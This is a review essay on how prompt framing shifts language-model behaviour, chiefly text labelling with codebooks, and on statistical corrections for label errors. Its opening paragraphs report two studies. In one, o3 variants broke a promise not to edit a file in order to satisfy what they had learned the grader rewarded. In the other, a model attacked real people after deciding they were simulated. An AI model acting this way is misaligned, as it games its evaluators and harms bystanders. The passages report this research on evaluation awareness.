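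An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows how strongly a model's beliefs about its grader can affect its behavior. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the researchers trained two copies of a late version of OpenAI's o3 on documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finished tasks. The other learned that the leaders valued finished tasks but the grader rewarded honesty. Each copy then promised not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish its work. The first broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%, so both usually did what they had learned the grader rewarded, even though the leaders valued something else. The researchers put the claims into training because the model might have taken a statement in the prompt as a sign of a test.

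Suspicion of a test can also make behaviour worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The model may therefore have used its belief in a simulation more to excuse the attacks than as a reason for them. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

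All of these experiments tested agents carrying out tasks, and none measured labels or survey answers. But the purpose of some questionnaires is easy to guess, such as those that ask about stereotypes. Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models seemed unbiased when asked about stereotypes directly but showed bias when they assigned roles to people. Either demand characteristics or training that taught the models only to reject open stereotypes would produce that pattern. Telling the two apart would require running the same role assignments with and without a stated purpose.

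## How much does framing matter when a model labels text from a codebook?

A good codebook gives a model much more guidance than most of the prompts in the experiments so far. If it defines hostility in detail, explains how to label doubtful cases and includes worked examples, changes in format or wording should affect the label less. Recent evidence supports this for some tasks but not for others.

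### The case that framing matters little

The largest test, *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026), supports using codebooks. It covers about 703,000 classifications by GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, and two open Qwen 3.5 models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. The texts were messages people wrote during economics experiments. In one task, the model decided whether a message contained a promise or empty talk. In the other two, it rated the level of strategic reasoning, from 0 to 3 in a voting game and from 0 to 5 in coordination games.

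Çelebi and Penczynski took codebooks written for human coders, removed material such as payment details, and divided the rest into category definitions, a description of the game, worked examples and, for the reasoning tasks, the theory behind the categories. They then varied these parts separately. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy without extra reasoning.

| Prompt | Promises | Reasoning in voting game | Reasoning in coordination games |
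|---|---|---|---|
| One line on the categories | 73% | 47% | 50% |
| One line and examples | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Full text, no examples | 74% | 81% | 81% |
| Full text and examples | 88% | 84% | 82% |

Examples raised accuracy by 17 to 37 points when the rest of the prompt had only one line on the categories. On the reasoning tasks, the full text helped about as much as the examples, or more. On promises, the full text added only 1 point, probably because GPT-5.4 already had a usable idea of a promise and needed examples to learn what these researchers counted as one.

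Changes in presentation had much smaller effects once the prompt contained the full text. Çelebi and Penczynski replaced headings and bullet lists with other layouts, and added or removed a sentence naming the type of game and another giving the model an expert role. Across the four models, 12 of 48 layout comparisons were significant with the one-line prompt, but 2 of 48 were with the full text. For the two sentences, the count fell from 18 of 36 to 4 of 36. The effects also varied in direction, so no layout or role was reliably better.

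Other changes mattered just as little. Translating the codebook into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than 1 point in every model when the prompt had no examples. GPT-5.4 did about as well with the original codebook, which included payment instructions, as with the cleaned version. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text didn't significantly change GPT-5.4's performance either.

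Reasoning did not make up for missing definitions, which makes sense because a model cannot work out the convention that separates level 1 from level 2 from the message alone. With the one-line prompt, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 10 points on promises and 20 on the coordination games, but lowered it by 12 on the voting game. With the full text, reasoning had no significant effect on any task.

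Çelebi and Penczynski attribute most earlier reports of unstable labels to thin prompts or weak models. The best-known factorial study from 2024, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues), fits that description. It collected 362,928 labels from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Falcon 7B, using 16 prompts that covered every combination of four choices: definitions or none, a label or a numerical score, an explanation or none, and standard or concise wording.

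The effects were large and depended on the model. Adding definitions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in labeling the framing of news headlines from 53% to 68%. On the same task, it cut PaLM 2's share of usable answers from 40% to less than 1%, largely because the model refused to answer. Asking GPT-3.5 to explain its labels cut the share of film reviews it called "somewhat positive" from 33% to 17% and lowered its accuracy on sentiment from 46% to 36%. These models are several generations old, so the size of the effects is mainly of historical interest.

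### What the large test leaves out

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, GPT-5.4's agreement with human coders ranged from 82% to 88%. The paper's summary gives this range for all four models, but with the full codebook and examples, GPT-5.4-nano scored 71% on the coordination games and the small Qwen model scored 68%.

More importantly, Çelebi and Penczynski scored the models only on messages that both human coders had labelled the same way. Before the coders resolved their differences, their agreement on promises was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. With two labels, this means they disagreed on up to a quarter of the messages. Leaving out the doubtful messages, whose labels change most easily, makes every prompt look more stable.

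The significance test can also miss changes that cancel out, because it compares only how many answers become right with how many become wrong. Its threshold was also strict (p < 0.001). If 10% of the 493 voting-game messages switched between right and wrong, the two accuracies would have to differ by almost 5 points to count as significant. The paraphrasing results are stronger evidence of stability than a nonsignificant result alone, because paraphrasing changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

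One effect met even the strict threshold. With the full text in the prompt, adding one sentence that named the type of game raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 on the coordination games. The codebook already described the game, so the sentence added little or no information. The effect is small, but it occurred in the strongest of the four models.

Çelebi and Penczynski call their setting a best case. Their players wrote short messages under fixed rules, and game theory defined the reasoning levels. Social-media comments vary far more, and few codebooks on hostility can draw on a theory that exact.

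### Contested categories

Unlike a level of strategic reasoning, a protest has no definition that researchers agree on. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) compares the definitions in four real codebooks and finds that they differ, so a model can't infer a researcher's definition from the word "protest" alone.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a definition from the effect of its wording. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the same texts under competing definitions from published research, and under paraphrases that kept a definition's rules. The models could answer "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". The table shows the range of flip rates across the three models.

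| Concept | Competing definitions | Paraphrases of one definition |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 40–47% | 6–12% |
| Assassination | 40–54% | 12–15% |
| Terrorism | 22–41% | 11–14% |
| Climate contrarianism | 20–30% | 8–12% |
| Hate speech | 3–5% | 1–2% |

The differences in the first column are mostly a legitimate effect of the codebook's content. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, stopped counting labour strikes when it revised its codebook in 2024. Under the new edition, Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 in the other direction. All three models excluded a picket by striking nurses and gave the new rule as the reason.

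The second column shows framing effects, which are sizable for the first four concepts. Chance explains little of them in Gemma and Qwen, which ran without random sampling and both reproduced about 99% of their labels for four of the concepts on a different computing platform. Sonnet was less stable. Repeating the same prompt changed 5% of its protest labels and 12% of its assassination labels, so chance alone may explain why 12% of its assassination labels changed between paraphrases.

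These results are compatible with the tiny effects of paraphrasing in the economics experiments. Mamaev and colleagues counted every changed label, whereas Çelebi and Penczynski measured accuracy. Mamaev and colleagues also deliberately included doubtful cases of protest and assassination, such as failed attempts and very small crowds. A third label also adds another boundary between categories where an item's label can change.

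The low flip rates for hate speech also need careful interpretation, because the models labelled no more than 3.3% of those comments as hate speech under any definition. For Gemma, the share ranged from 0.3% to 2.8%, while a paraphrase changed 1.6% of all labels. Some of those changes involved "indeterminate", but even a low flip rate across 600 comments could mean that a paraphrase changes a large part of the small set labelled as hate speech, which is the set a researcher wants to find.

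A model can follow a definition in general but still apply it inconsistently. Two definitions of assassination were identical except that the stricter one also required the victim to die. Any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one, yet the models rejected 4.5% to 9.6% of such texts under the looser definition.

### When the model keeps its own idea of a category

Casanova and colleagues found that models' errors were harder to correct in their study of toxic comments. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models had made when given just the task name. In a further test, the researchers gave the model examples, then the definition, and finally asked it to reconsider. Together, these three steps corrected just 18.7% of the errors.

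The correct definitions raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0% and changed 11.3% of the labels. So for every 100 comments, they corrected about 6.5 labels and made about 4.8 wrong. The hate-speech definition from another dataset, mentioned earlier, did slightly better than the correct ones.

Casanova and colleagues attribute this to the concept of toxicity that each model acquired in training. They asked each model to describe the concept in its own words and measured how similar the description was to the dataset's definition. Models whose descriptions were closer to the definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (partial correlation 0.41). But the experiment did not manipulate the models' concepts, so it cannot establish the cause. Some persistent "errors" may also come from human labels that do not match the written definition.

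The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether a definition matched the dataset. It averaged 87% without a definition and stayed between 85% and 91% with one, right or wrong. The study tested older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, and its definitions of toxicity overlapped more than some of those that Mamaev and colleagues compared.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test by attaching the definitions in political codebooks to the wrong labels, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". On news reports of protests, Mistral 7B labeled 11% of texts according to the swapped definitions and 56% according to the original ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 24.5% and 57%.

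A person given such a codebook might well suspect a misprint, so a model that keeps the usual meaning of "rally" is not obviously wrong. The experiment shows that models can follow the usual meaning of a label's name instead of its definition. In Lin's experiment with nonsense labels, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 applied the definitions almost perfectly. A researcher who needs a common word in an unusual sense may therefore get better results by replacing it with a neutral code, though the two studies tested different models and tasks.

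Examples changed the models' behaviour much more than definitions did. Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a new label and supplied labelled examples similar to each text. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's score for following the new pairing was below 0.03 when the examples kept their old labels and between 0.49 and 0.70 when the same examples carried the new ones. A researcher who revises a definition but keeps the old examples may therefore still get the old category.

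Examples do not always overcome a model's tendencies, especially on subjective tasks such as recognising emotion or judging morality. Casanova and colleagues found that examples corrected 45% of errors on irony and on whether a sentence was subjective. They used four examples drawn at random, while the promise codebook had 21 written to show where the category begins and ends. That difference may explain part of the gap between a modest gain and GPT-5.4's gain of 17 points. The labels on the examples can also be at fault, because labels chosen by majority vote among coders with different standards may not follow any single rule.

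A party's name in a political text can activate what a model already associates with that party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had models judge whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral, and found that the labels changed with the party name attached. People in an earlier version of the experiment showed this bias only for parties at the extremes, but the models also showed it for centre-left and centre-right parties. Whether this is an error depends on the codebook. The name can help a coder interpret an ambiguous statement, but it should have no effect if the rule is to judge the words alone.

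### Collapse onto a few labels

A codebook's rule for doubtful cases can also bias the labels. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social-media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. They told the models to answer "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when unsure.

The models labelled about 75% of topics "Other" and about 80% of sentiments "Neutral". They marked 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a reference set that Pramanik and colleagues had calibrated against human judgement. The researchers call this label collapse. But the prompt told the models to answer "No" when unsure, and a careful human coder would also follow that rule. Only a comparison with a prompt that lacks the rule could show whether the models were following it or failing to recognise hate in Bengali.

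Percent agreement between models doesn't reveal the problem. If two models each marked a random 2% of comments as sarcastic, they would agree on 96% of comments, nearly always because both labeled the comment "No". Kappa would be zero, and it was about −0.001 for sarcasm across the four models in the Bengali data.

When Mamaev and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to identify fake news, it gave at least 98.8% of the texts the same label under five of the six prompts. The texts were single-sentence claims, but some definitions required facts about the outlet that published the claim. Sonnet received up to 50 texts at a time. When it labelled one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed from "indeterminate" to "exclude".

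Sonnet's flip rate between competing definitions of fake news was 61%, the highest in the study. This rate mostly reflects which label Sonnet happened to choose for each of twelve batches, rather than how it judged the 600 claims. A capable model can therefore label text erratically if the codebook requires information that the text doesn't contain.

### People given the same changes

Some instability may be normal for any coder. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* tested this with five open models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and paid annotators in the United States. Ten people labelled each text under each version of the instructions, and each person saw only one version per task. The models answered 100 times per text and version.

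The study measures how much the distribution of answers differs from the distribution under the original instructions, where 0 means no difference. The table shows the results for rating how offensive a text is.

| Change to the instructions | Distance, five models | Distance, people | Significant in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different number of grades | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Stronger or weaker label words | 0.19–0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
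| Definitions added | 0.16–0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.19–0.43 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Labels in capitals | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| Typing error in a label | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 | No |
| Request to be careful | 0.04–0.15 | 0.30 | No |
| One conjunction changed | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | No |

The distances for people are not directly comparable with those for models because, with only ten people per text, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.3, as the harmless change of a conjunction shows. The significance tests are more informative, and they suggest that new label sets, added definitions and a request for confidence change how both people and models label texts. New label sets and added definitions also change the content of the task, so not all of the difference in labels is a framing effect.

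Typing errors and changes in label order sometimes affected people's labels. Reversing the label order shifted their ratings of offensiveness. When people labelled emotions, shuffling the labels had no significant effect, but a typing error in a label and a request to be careful each did. The evidence for these smaller effects is weak because the tests treat all answers as independent, although each person labelled 20 texts. A few unusually strict people in one group could therefore produce a difference.

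A model changing its label when the options change is therefore poor evidence of a flaw that only models have. Sensitivity to capital letters is better evidence, because two of the five models shifted by 0.35 or more while people showed no significant change. We don't know whether newer models still react this way to capitals.

### When to expect an effect

The effect of framing depends mostly on the type of category. Wording had little effect on accuracy when human coders agreed and the codebook gave clear rules, but it changed around a tenth of the labels for contested concepts with many doubtful cases. A larger model does not remove this problem, because the disagreement is about what the category should include.

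A codebook can also omit rules that its coders use. *When F1 Is Not Enough* describes a codebook for identifying when someone claims credit for an achievement. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who had only the published document reached about 0.43. The original coders had apparently learned unwritten rules during training, which a model given only the document would not have.

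Model size matters most when the prompt is short. With the one-line prompt in Çelebi and Penczynski's experiment, layout had a significant effect in 6 of 12 comparisons for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, and in 1 to 3 of 12 for each of the other models. Size helped less with the sentences about the game and the expert role, which had a significant effect on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen in 5 of 9 comparisons. With the full text, none of that model's 21 comparisons was significant.

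More text does not always help a small model. On the voting game, both small models did best with full category definitions but little or no description of the game and its theory. With models like these, a researcher should keep the rules and examples and test whether the background helps.

A strong model with a detailed codebook for hostile comments will probably give a blatant insult the same label in any prompt layout. Its label for "Did you even open the article?" will likely keep changing with the layout until the codebook includes a rule for sarcastic questions or an example of one.

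## What do shifted labels do to the conclusions of a study?

Researchers usually label texts to compare groups. They might ask whether comments on one website are more hostile than those on another, or whether a forum became friendlier after its rules changed. Which texts are mislabeled affects the answer more than how many are.

### Errors that blur and errors that create

Suppose that 30% of the comments in one group and 40% in another are hostile, and that a model gets 15% of the labels wrong at random. It will label about 36% and 43% as hostile. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 7 because random errors pull both shares toward 50%. If the two groups had the same share, random errors would leave them equal apart from chance, so a significance test would find a false difference no more often than its significance level allows.

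Labelling errors can create a false difference between groups when the error rate depends on the variable being studied. For example, if two groups of 1,000 comments are each 30% hostile, and the question's framing makes the model wrongly label another 2% of the first group and 8% of the second as hostile, the labelled shares are 32% and 38%. The standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so z is about 2.8, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 studies. The researcher would report a difference that does not exist, even though 95% of the labels are correct. With 10,000 comments per group and the same error rates, z would be 8.9, so the false difference would look even more certain.

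A frame can cause more errors in one group than in another even if it affects every comment equally. In the additive model, a push of +0.5 turns a harmless comment "hostile" if its evidence lies between −0.5 and 0. If 2% of the first group's comments and 8% of the second's lie in that range, perhaps because people in the second group tease one another, the push mislabels 2% of one group and 8% of the other. Using the same prompt for every text therefore does not prevent unequal errors. Inflated judge scores can distort a comparison of two systems in the same way if one system gives more borderline answers.

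Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the log-odds of a bad reaction by 1.0. A labeller that got 15% of the records wrong at random produced an estimate of that effect of 0.62. A second labeller was 94% accurate but missed 25% of the reactions among patients on the new drug and 1% in the comparison group, which gave an estimate of 0.37. A third was equally accurate but mostly missed reactions in the comparison group, which gave an estimate of 1.43.

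Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight models. In a trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 pupils, human graders' scores had given an effect size of 0.44 on pupils' writing, while the models' scores gave effect sizes from 0.19 to 0.35. The other study asked whether Russian state television linked the country's officials to good economic news more than to bad. Crowd workers' labels had shown that it did, but labels from two of the eight models led to the opposite conclusion. The choice of labeller therefore changed the results, although Yang and Wang varied the model rather than the framing, and the crowd workers may also have made mistakes.

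### LLM hacking

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often label errors change a study's conclusion. They define LLM hacking as a wrong conclusion that results from the researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. LLM hacking happens earlier, when the researcher produces the data, and it can be accidental or deliberate.

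Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and survey answers. Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, some from earlier studies and some newly written paraphrases, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers split each dataset into two groups, either by information such as the author's gender or by whether the text contained a keyword, and formed 2,361 hypotheses that a label is more common in one group than in the other.

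They tested each hypothesis twice, once with human labels and once with a model's, and treated the human result as correct. The model's labels could show a difference where the human labels showed none, show none where the human labels showed one, or show a significant difference in the opposite direction.

| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
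|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27% | 32% | 4% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's 31% is the average of its error rates for hypotheses without a real difference (26%) and with one (36%, from 32% missed plus 4% reversed), so it can differ from the share of all hypotheses that came out wrong.

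Random labels hardly ever revealed a real difference, but they created a false one only 8% of the time, close to the 5% the test allows. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate but created false differences three times as often as random labels did, which we would expect if many of its errors depend on the group. Larger models missed and reversed fewer real differences, but size had a weaker and less consistent effect on false ones. The rate of false differences fell from 33% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 27% for the largest, but it was 26% for both the smallest and the largest Llama.

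Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's give 0.04, that counts as a false difference, although the two results are nearly identical. The rate of false differences approached 70% when the human p-value was close to 0.05, but it was also high when the p-value was far from 0.05, so borderline cases do not explain all of these errors.

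### What lowers the risk

The risk varied widely by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. More accurate labels usually meant a lower risk, but one combination of model and prompt scored 93% on F1, a measure of accuracy, and still had a risk of 50%. Agreement among human coders did not predict the risk.

Detailed prompts and prompts with examples did slightly better, but these two features accounted for about 0.1% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could explain. That figure understates the influence of prompts because it excludes differences between paraphrases. It also excludes any effect a prompt has by improving accuracy, since the analysis counts accuracy separately.

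### Producing a result on purpose

A researcher who wants a particular result can try many combinations of model and prompt and report only one. For 94% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%.

We should expect high figures with 90 or more combinations per task. If 90 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99%. But the figures for false and hidden differences were still about 70% and 68% when Baumann and colleagues used only the seven best models, a restriction that might reassure a reviewer. A reader of the finished paper would see only one respectable model and one sensible prompt, not the other combinations that could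 have been used.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, normally limits such searching. It works poorly with language models because a researcher can secretly run the model before registering the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the prompt and settings, then using the first suitable model released afterwards.

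Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. They assumed that none were, since public chatbots did not yet exist. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which is about half the time. Combinations of prompt and settings that produced a false result with one model failed to produce one with the next model in 74% of cases on the first question and 73% on the second. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol with Grok 4.20, the first eligible new model. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false result with the previous model did not produce one with Grok 4.20.

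The calorie result is weaker than it looks. A false result meant that the model chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 people. A model guessing at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would fail to recur 69% of the time even if the protocol did nothing. The peer reviews provide better evidence, because a model that recognises them all as human cannot cross the threshold by luck. The protocol also cannot remove a bias that successive models share.

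### Replies from 2026

Baumann and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and no study seems to have repeated their full design with newer ones. Two papers from 2026 report more favourable results for model labels.

*GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), a paper supported by OpenAI, tested how rewording a prompt changed GPT's ratings of 300 excerpts from State of the Union speeches on ten attributes, such as populism. It used 100 rewordings, including mock-archaic English and internet slang. The average correlation with the ratings from the standard prompt was between 0.76 and 0.98, depending on the attribute.

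A high correlation between old and new ratings does not rule out errors tied to a group. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and a new prompt adds 6 points to every speech by one party's presidents, who gave about half of the speeches. The correlation can still be 0.99, but a comparison of the parties would be wrong by 6 points. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt will bias the results if it leads the model to rate one group higher.

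Another of their tests addresses this problem more directly. A model might rate a left-wing politician's speech as pro-environment because of the politician's other views, and its errors would then correlate with party. They generated speeches for British Labour politicians with and without passages on the environment. The average rating for environmentalism was 94 with the passages and 2 without them, so the model inferred almost nothing from party. When they removed environmental content from real reports on local business rules, ratings of environmental regulation fell by 81%. The remaining 19% could come from inference or from content they failed to remove.

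*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) questions the use of human labels as the standard for judging models. It compares 13 models with three trained coders and 165 crowd workers on texts from 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with the trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and both kinds of disagreement occurred mostly on the same texts. Some of the conclusions that change when a model labels the texts might therefore also change with a different human coder. Baumann and colleagues could not detect this because they left out texts on which people disagreed.

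### Correcting the labels with a human sample

A researcher can estimate the errors by having people label a random sample of the same texts. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced one such method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023, and Naoki Egami and colleagues developed another, design-based supervised learning (DSL), at about the same time. For a share or other mean, the basic correction is

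corrected mean = model's mean over all texts + mean of (human label − model label) in the sample

The model labelled 38% of the 1,000 comments in the second group as hostile. Suppose people label a random 200 of them and call 31% hostile, while the model called 39% of the same 200 hostile. The corrected share is 38% + (31% − 39%) = 30%. The sample does not have to match the whole group exactly, because the formula uses it only to measure the gap between the two sets of labels.

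DSL gives each text a corrected label, which the researcher can then use in a regression. In its simplest form, unchecked texts keep the model's label. If people checked one text in five, DSL adds five times the human-minus-model gap to the model's label for each checked text, because each one represents five texts. A checked false positive therefore becomes 1 − 5 = −4, which is not a meaningful label for a single comment, but the corrected labels are right on average. With 16 false positives in the sample, the total falls by 16 × 5 = 80, from 380 to 300, which is again 30%. The researcher can check doubtful texts more often than others, as long as every text has a known chance of selection above zero.

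The correction must also be allowed to differ between groups. If the researcher subtracted the pooled average error of 5 points from each group's share, the shares would become 27% and 33%, and the false difference of 6 points would remain. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give the general rule for a regression in which the label is the outcome. The researcher regresses the model's errors in the sample on the same variables and subtracts those coefficients from the original ones. Here the original difference is 6 points and the difference in errors is 8 − 2 = 6 points, so the corrected difference is zero.

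### The price of the correction

Correcting the estimate widens its interval, because the error rate is itself an estimate. If the model's only mistakes are false positives, the 95% interval for the second group's share grows from ±3.0 points to ±4.4, but the uncorrected interval is centred on the wrong number. Using only the 200 human labels would give ±6.4 points.

The wider interval makes real differences harder to find. With 200 checked comments in each group, a true difference of 6 points would be significant a little over half the time, compared with about four times in five if people had labelled all 2,000.

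Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on bills from the US Congress that trained coders had sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250 of them, and estimated how topics related to facts such as the sponsor's party. They counted how often the 95% interval contained the answer from the full set of human labels. The table shows the median and 5th percentile of this share across combinations of topic, fact and prompt.

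| Model | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, worst 5% | Corrected, median | Corrected, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

Uncorrected labels from GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini often did nearly as well as corrected ones, but a researcher without human labels could not have known when the uncorrected labels would fail. In every combination, the corrected estimates had a smaller average squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

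Baumann and colleagues report less favorable results for corrections. In their tests, they lowered the rate of false differences to about 5%, but corrections also raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human labels and uncorrected model labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower than any method that included a model.

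Differences in the accuracy of the models' labels may explain much of this disagreement. The basic correction improves on the human sample only if the difference between the human and model labels varies less from text to text than the human labels do. If 30% of comments are hostile and errors are equally common in both directions, the model must mislabel fewer than 21% of all comments. Many models probably met the equivalent condition for the topics of bills, but Baumann and colleagues included small models and tasks with very low accuracy.

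A correction also reduces what a researcher can gain by trying many prompts. Ludwig and colleagues point out that corrected estimates from different prompts and models are all estimates of the same quantity. They still vary by chance, so a determined researcher could pick a favourable one, but from a smaller range.

### When the human labels have framing effects

The correction moves an estimate toward what the human coders would have said about all the texts. If the form of the question changes the coders' answers, the corrected estimate includes that effect. Different screen designs, for example, produced hate-speech rates from 27% to 34% for the same tweets. Suppose the coders' screen adds 5 percentage points to the share of comments they call hostile. The corrected share will be about 35% instead of 30%, and the confidence interval will not account for the added 5 points because it reflects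 only sampling error.

A comparison between groups can still be valid if the screen affects both equally, but it will not be if one group has more of the doubtful comments whose labels a screen can change. The model's labels had the same problem.

Coders should label the sample without seeing the model's labels, because they may otherwise accept some of its errors. If they accept half of its false positives in the second group, the measured error is 4 points instead of 8, and the corrected share is 34%.

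### Conditions for treating labels as measurements

Ludwig and colleagues first require that there be some procedure for labeling the concept, such as careful reading by an expert, whose labels the researcher would trust if time and money were unlimited. Without such a procedure, it makes no sense to speak of errors in the model's labels.

Their next condition is that there is no training leakage. The texts in the study must not be more likely to have appeared in the model's training data than the texts the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, unless the difference doesn't affect the answers. Leakage is a real risk, since GPT-4o completed 344 of 10,000 bill descriptions word for word when given the first half of each. A researcher can meet the condition by studying a complete collection or a random sample from it, but not by telling the model to ignore what it knows about later events.

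Finally, uncorrected model labels are safe for every possible analysis only if they match the trusted procedure's labels on every text. For a single regression with the label as the outcome, it is enough that the errors are unrelated to the explanatory variables. If the label is an explanatory variable, even random errors bias the coefficient. High accuracy does not guarantee that the labels meet either condition, so Ludwig and colleagues recommend a human-labelled sample whenever a researcher uses model labels to estimate a relationship. In their simulations, 125 human labels were enough to help substantially.

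Hostility may fail the first condition for some comments, because careful experts could disagree about them indefinitely. A researcher could define hostility as whatever a certain model labels hostile, but Ludwig and colleagues object that the concept would then change with every new model or prompt. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* instead proposes clarifying the codebook and then reporting bounds that do not assume one correct label per text. In a simple version of such a bound, if 30% of the comments in each group are clearly hostile and another 5% could fairly be labeled either way, the difference between the groups' shares of hostile comments lies between −5 and +5 percentage points. Having people label more comments would not narrow that range.

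## How can framing be separated from judgement?

Suppose a researcher asks a model many times whether each of 200 comments is hostile, listing "yes" first in half of the prompts and second in the other half. The comments fall into four kinds.

| Comments | "Yes" listed first | "Yes" listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | always "yes" | always "yes" |
| 64 | always "no" | always "no" |
| 24 | always "yes" | always "no" |
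| 24 | "yes" half of the time | "yes" half of the time |
| All 200 | 62% "yes" | 50% "yes" |

Reordering the options changes the share of comments the model labels hostile by 12 percentage points. To remove this effect, the researcher first has to decide what it means for the model to judge a comment.

### What could count as a judgement

On the strictest view, a judgement is an answer that stays the same across all equivalent presentations of a question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which tests how 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options, takes this view. It treats a choice that changes when the options are swapped or given different letters as a response to surface form, not as a preference.

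Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, defends a similar standard for truth. The argument draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it stays the same under every admissible change of viewpoint. A model can give a high probability to a falsehood that its training data often repeats, so a high probability is not enough to establish truth. By the strict standard, the model in the example has judged 152 comments, 88 as hostile and 64 as not, and has no judgement on the other 48.

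This standard can't be sufficient, since a model that answers "no" to everything meets it. It also depends on which changes count as equivalent, so someone has to decide which features of the question matter. Each version of the question added to the test can remove stable answers but never add any, so a long enough list might leave very few borderline comments with an answer that counts as a judgement.

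A less strict view treats a model's judgement as its average answer over all acceptable presentations. This view comes from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies to ratings by language models. Researchers use the theory to estimate how well a score would generalize to other conditions they consider equally acceptable. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) likewise treats its prompts as a sample from a wider universe of prompts.

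On this view the model's estimate for the 200 comments is 56%, and every comment gets a score. The drawback is that an average of 50% doesn't distinguish the 24 comments whose label depends entirely on the order from the 24 that the model labels effectively at random.

A judgement could also be a disposition that predicts what the model does in other situations. The label "hostile" would then count as a judgement if the model also removed the comment when working as a moderator. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) took a similar approach with 20 models, making them choose between tasks and then perform them. The models had stable preferences, such as avoiding tedious work, and these were stronger and more coherent in the more capable models.

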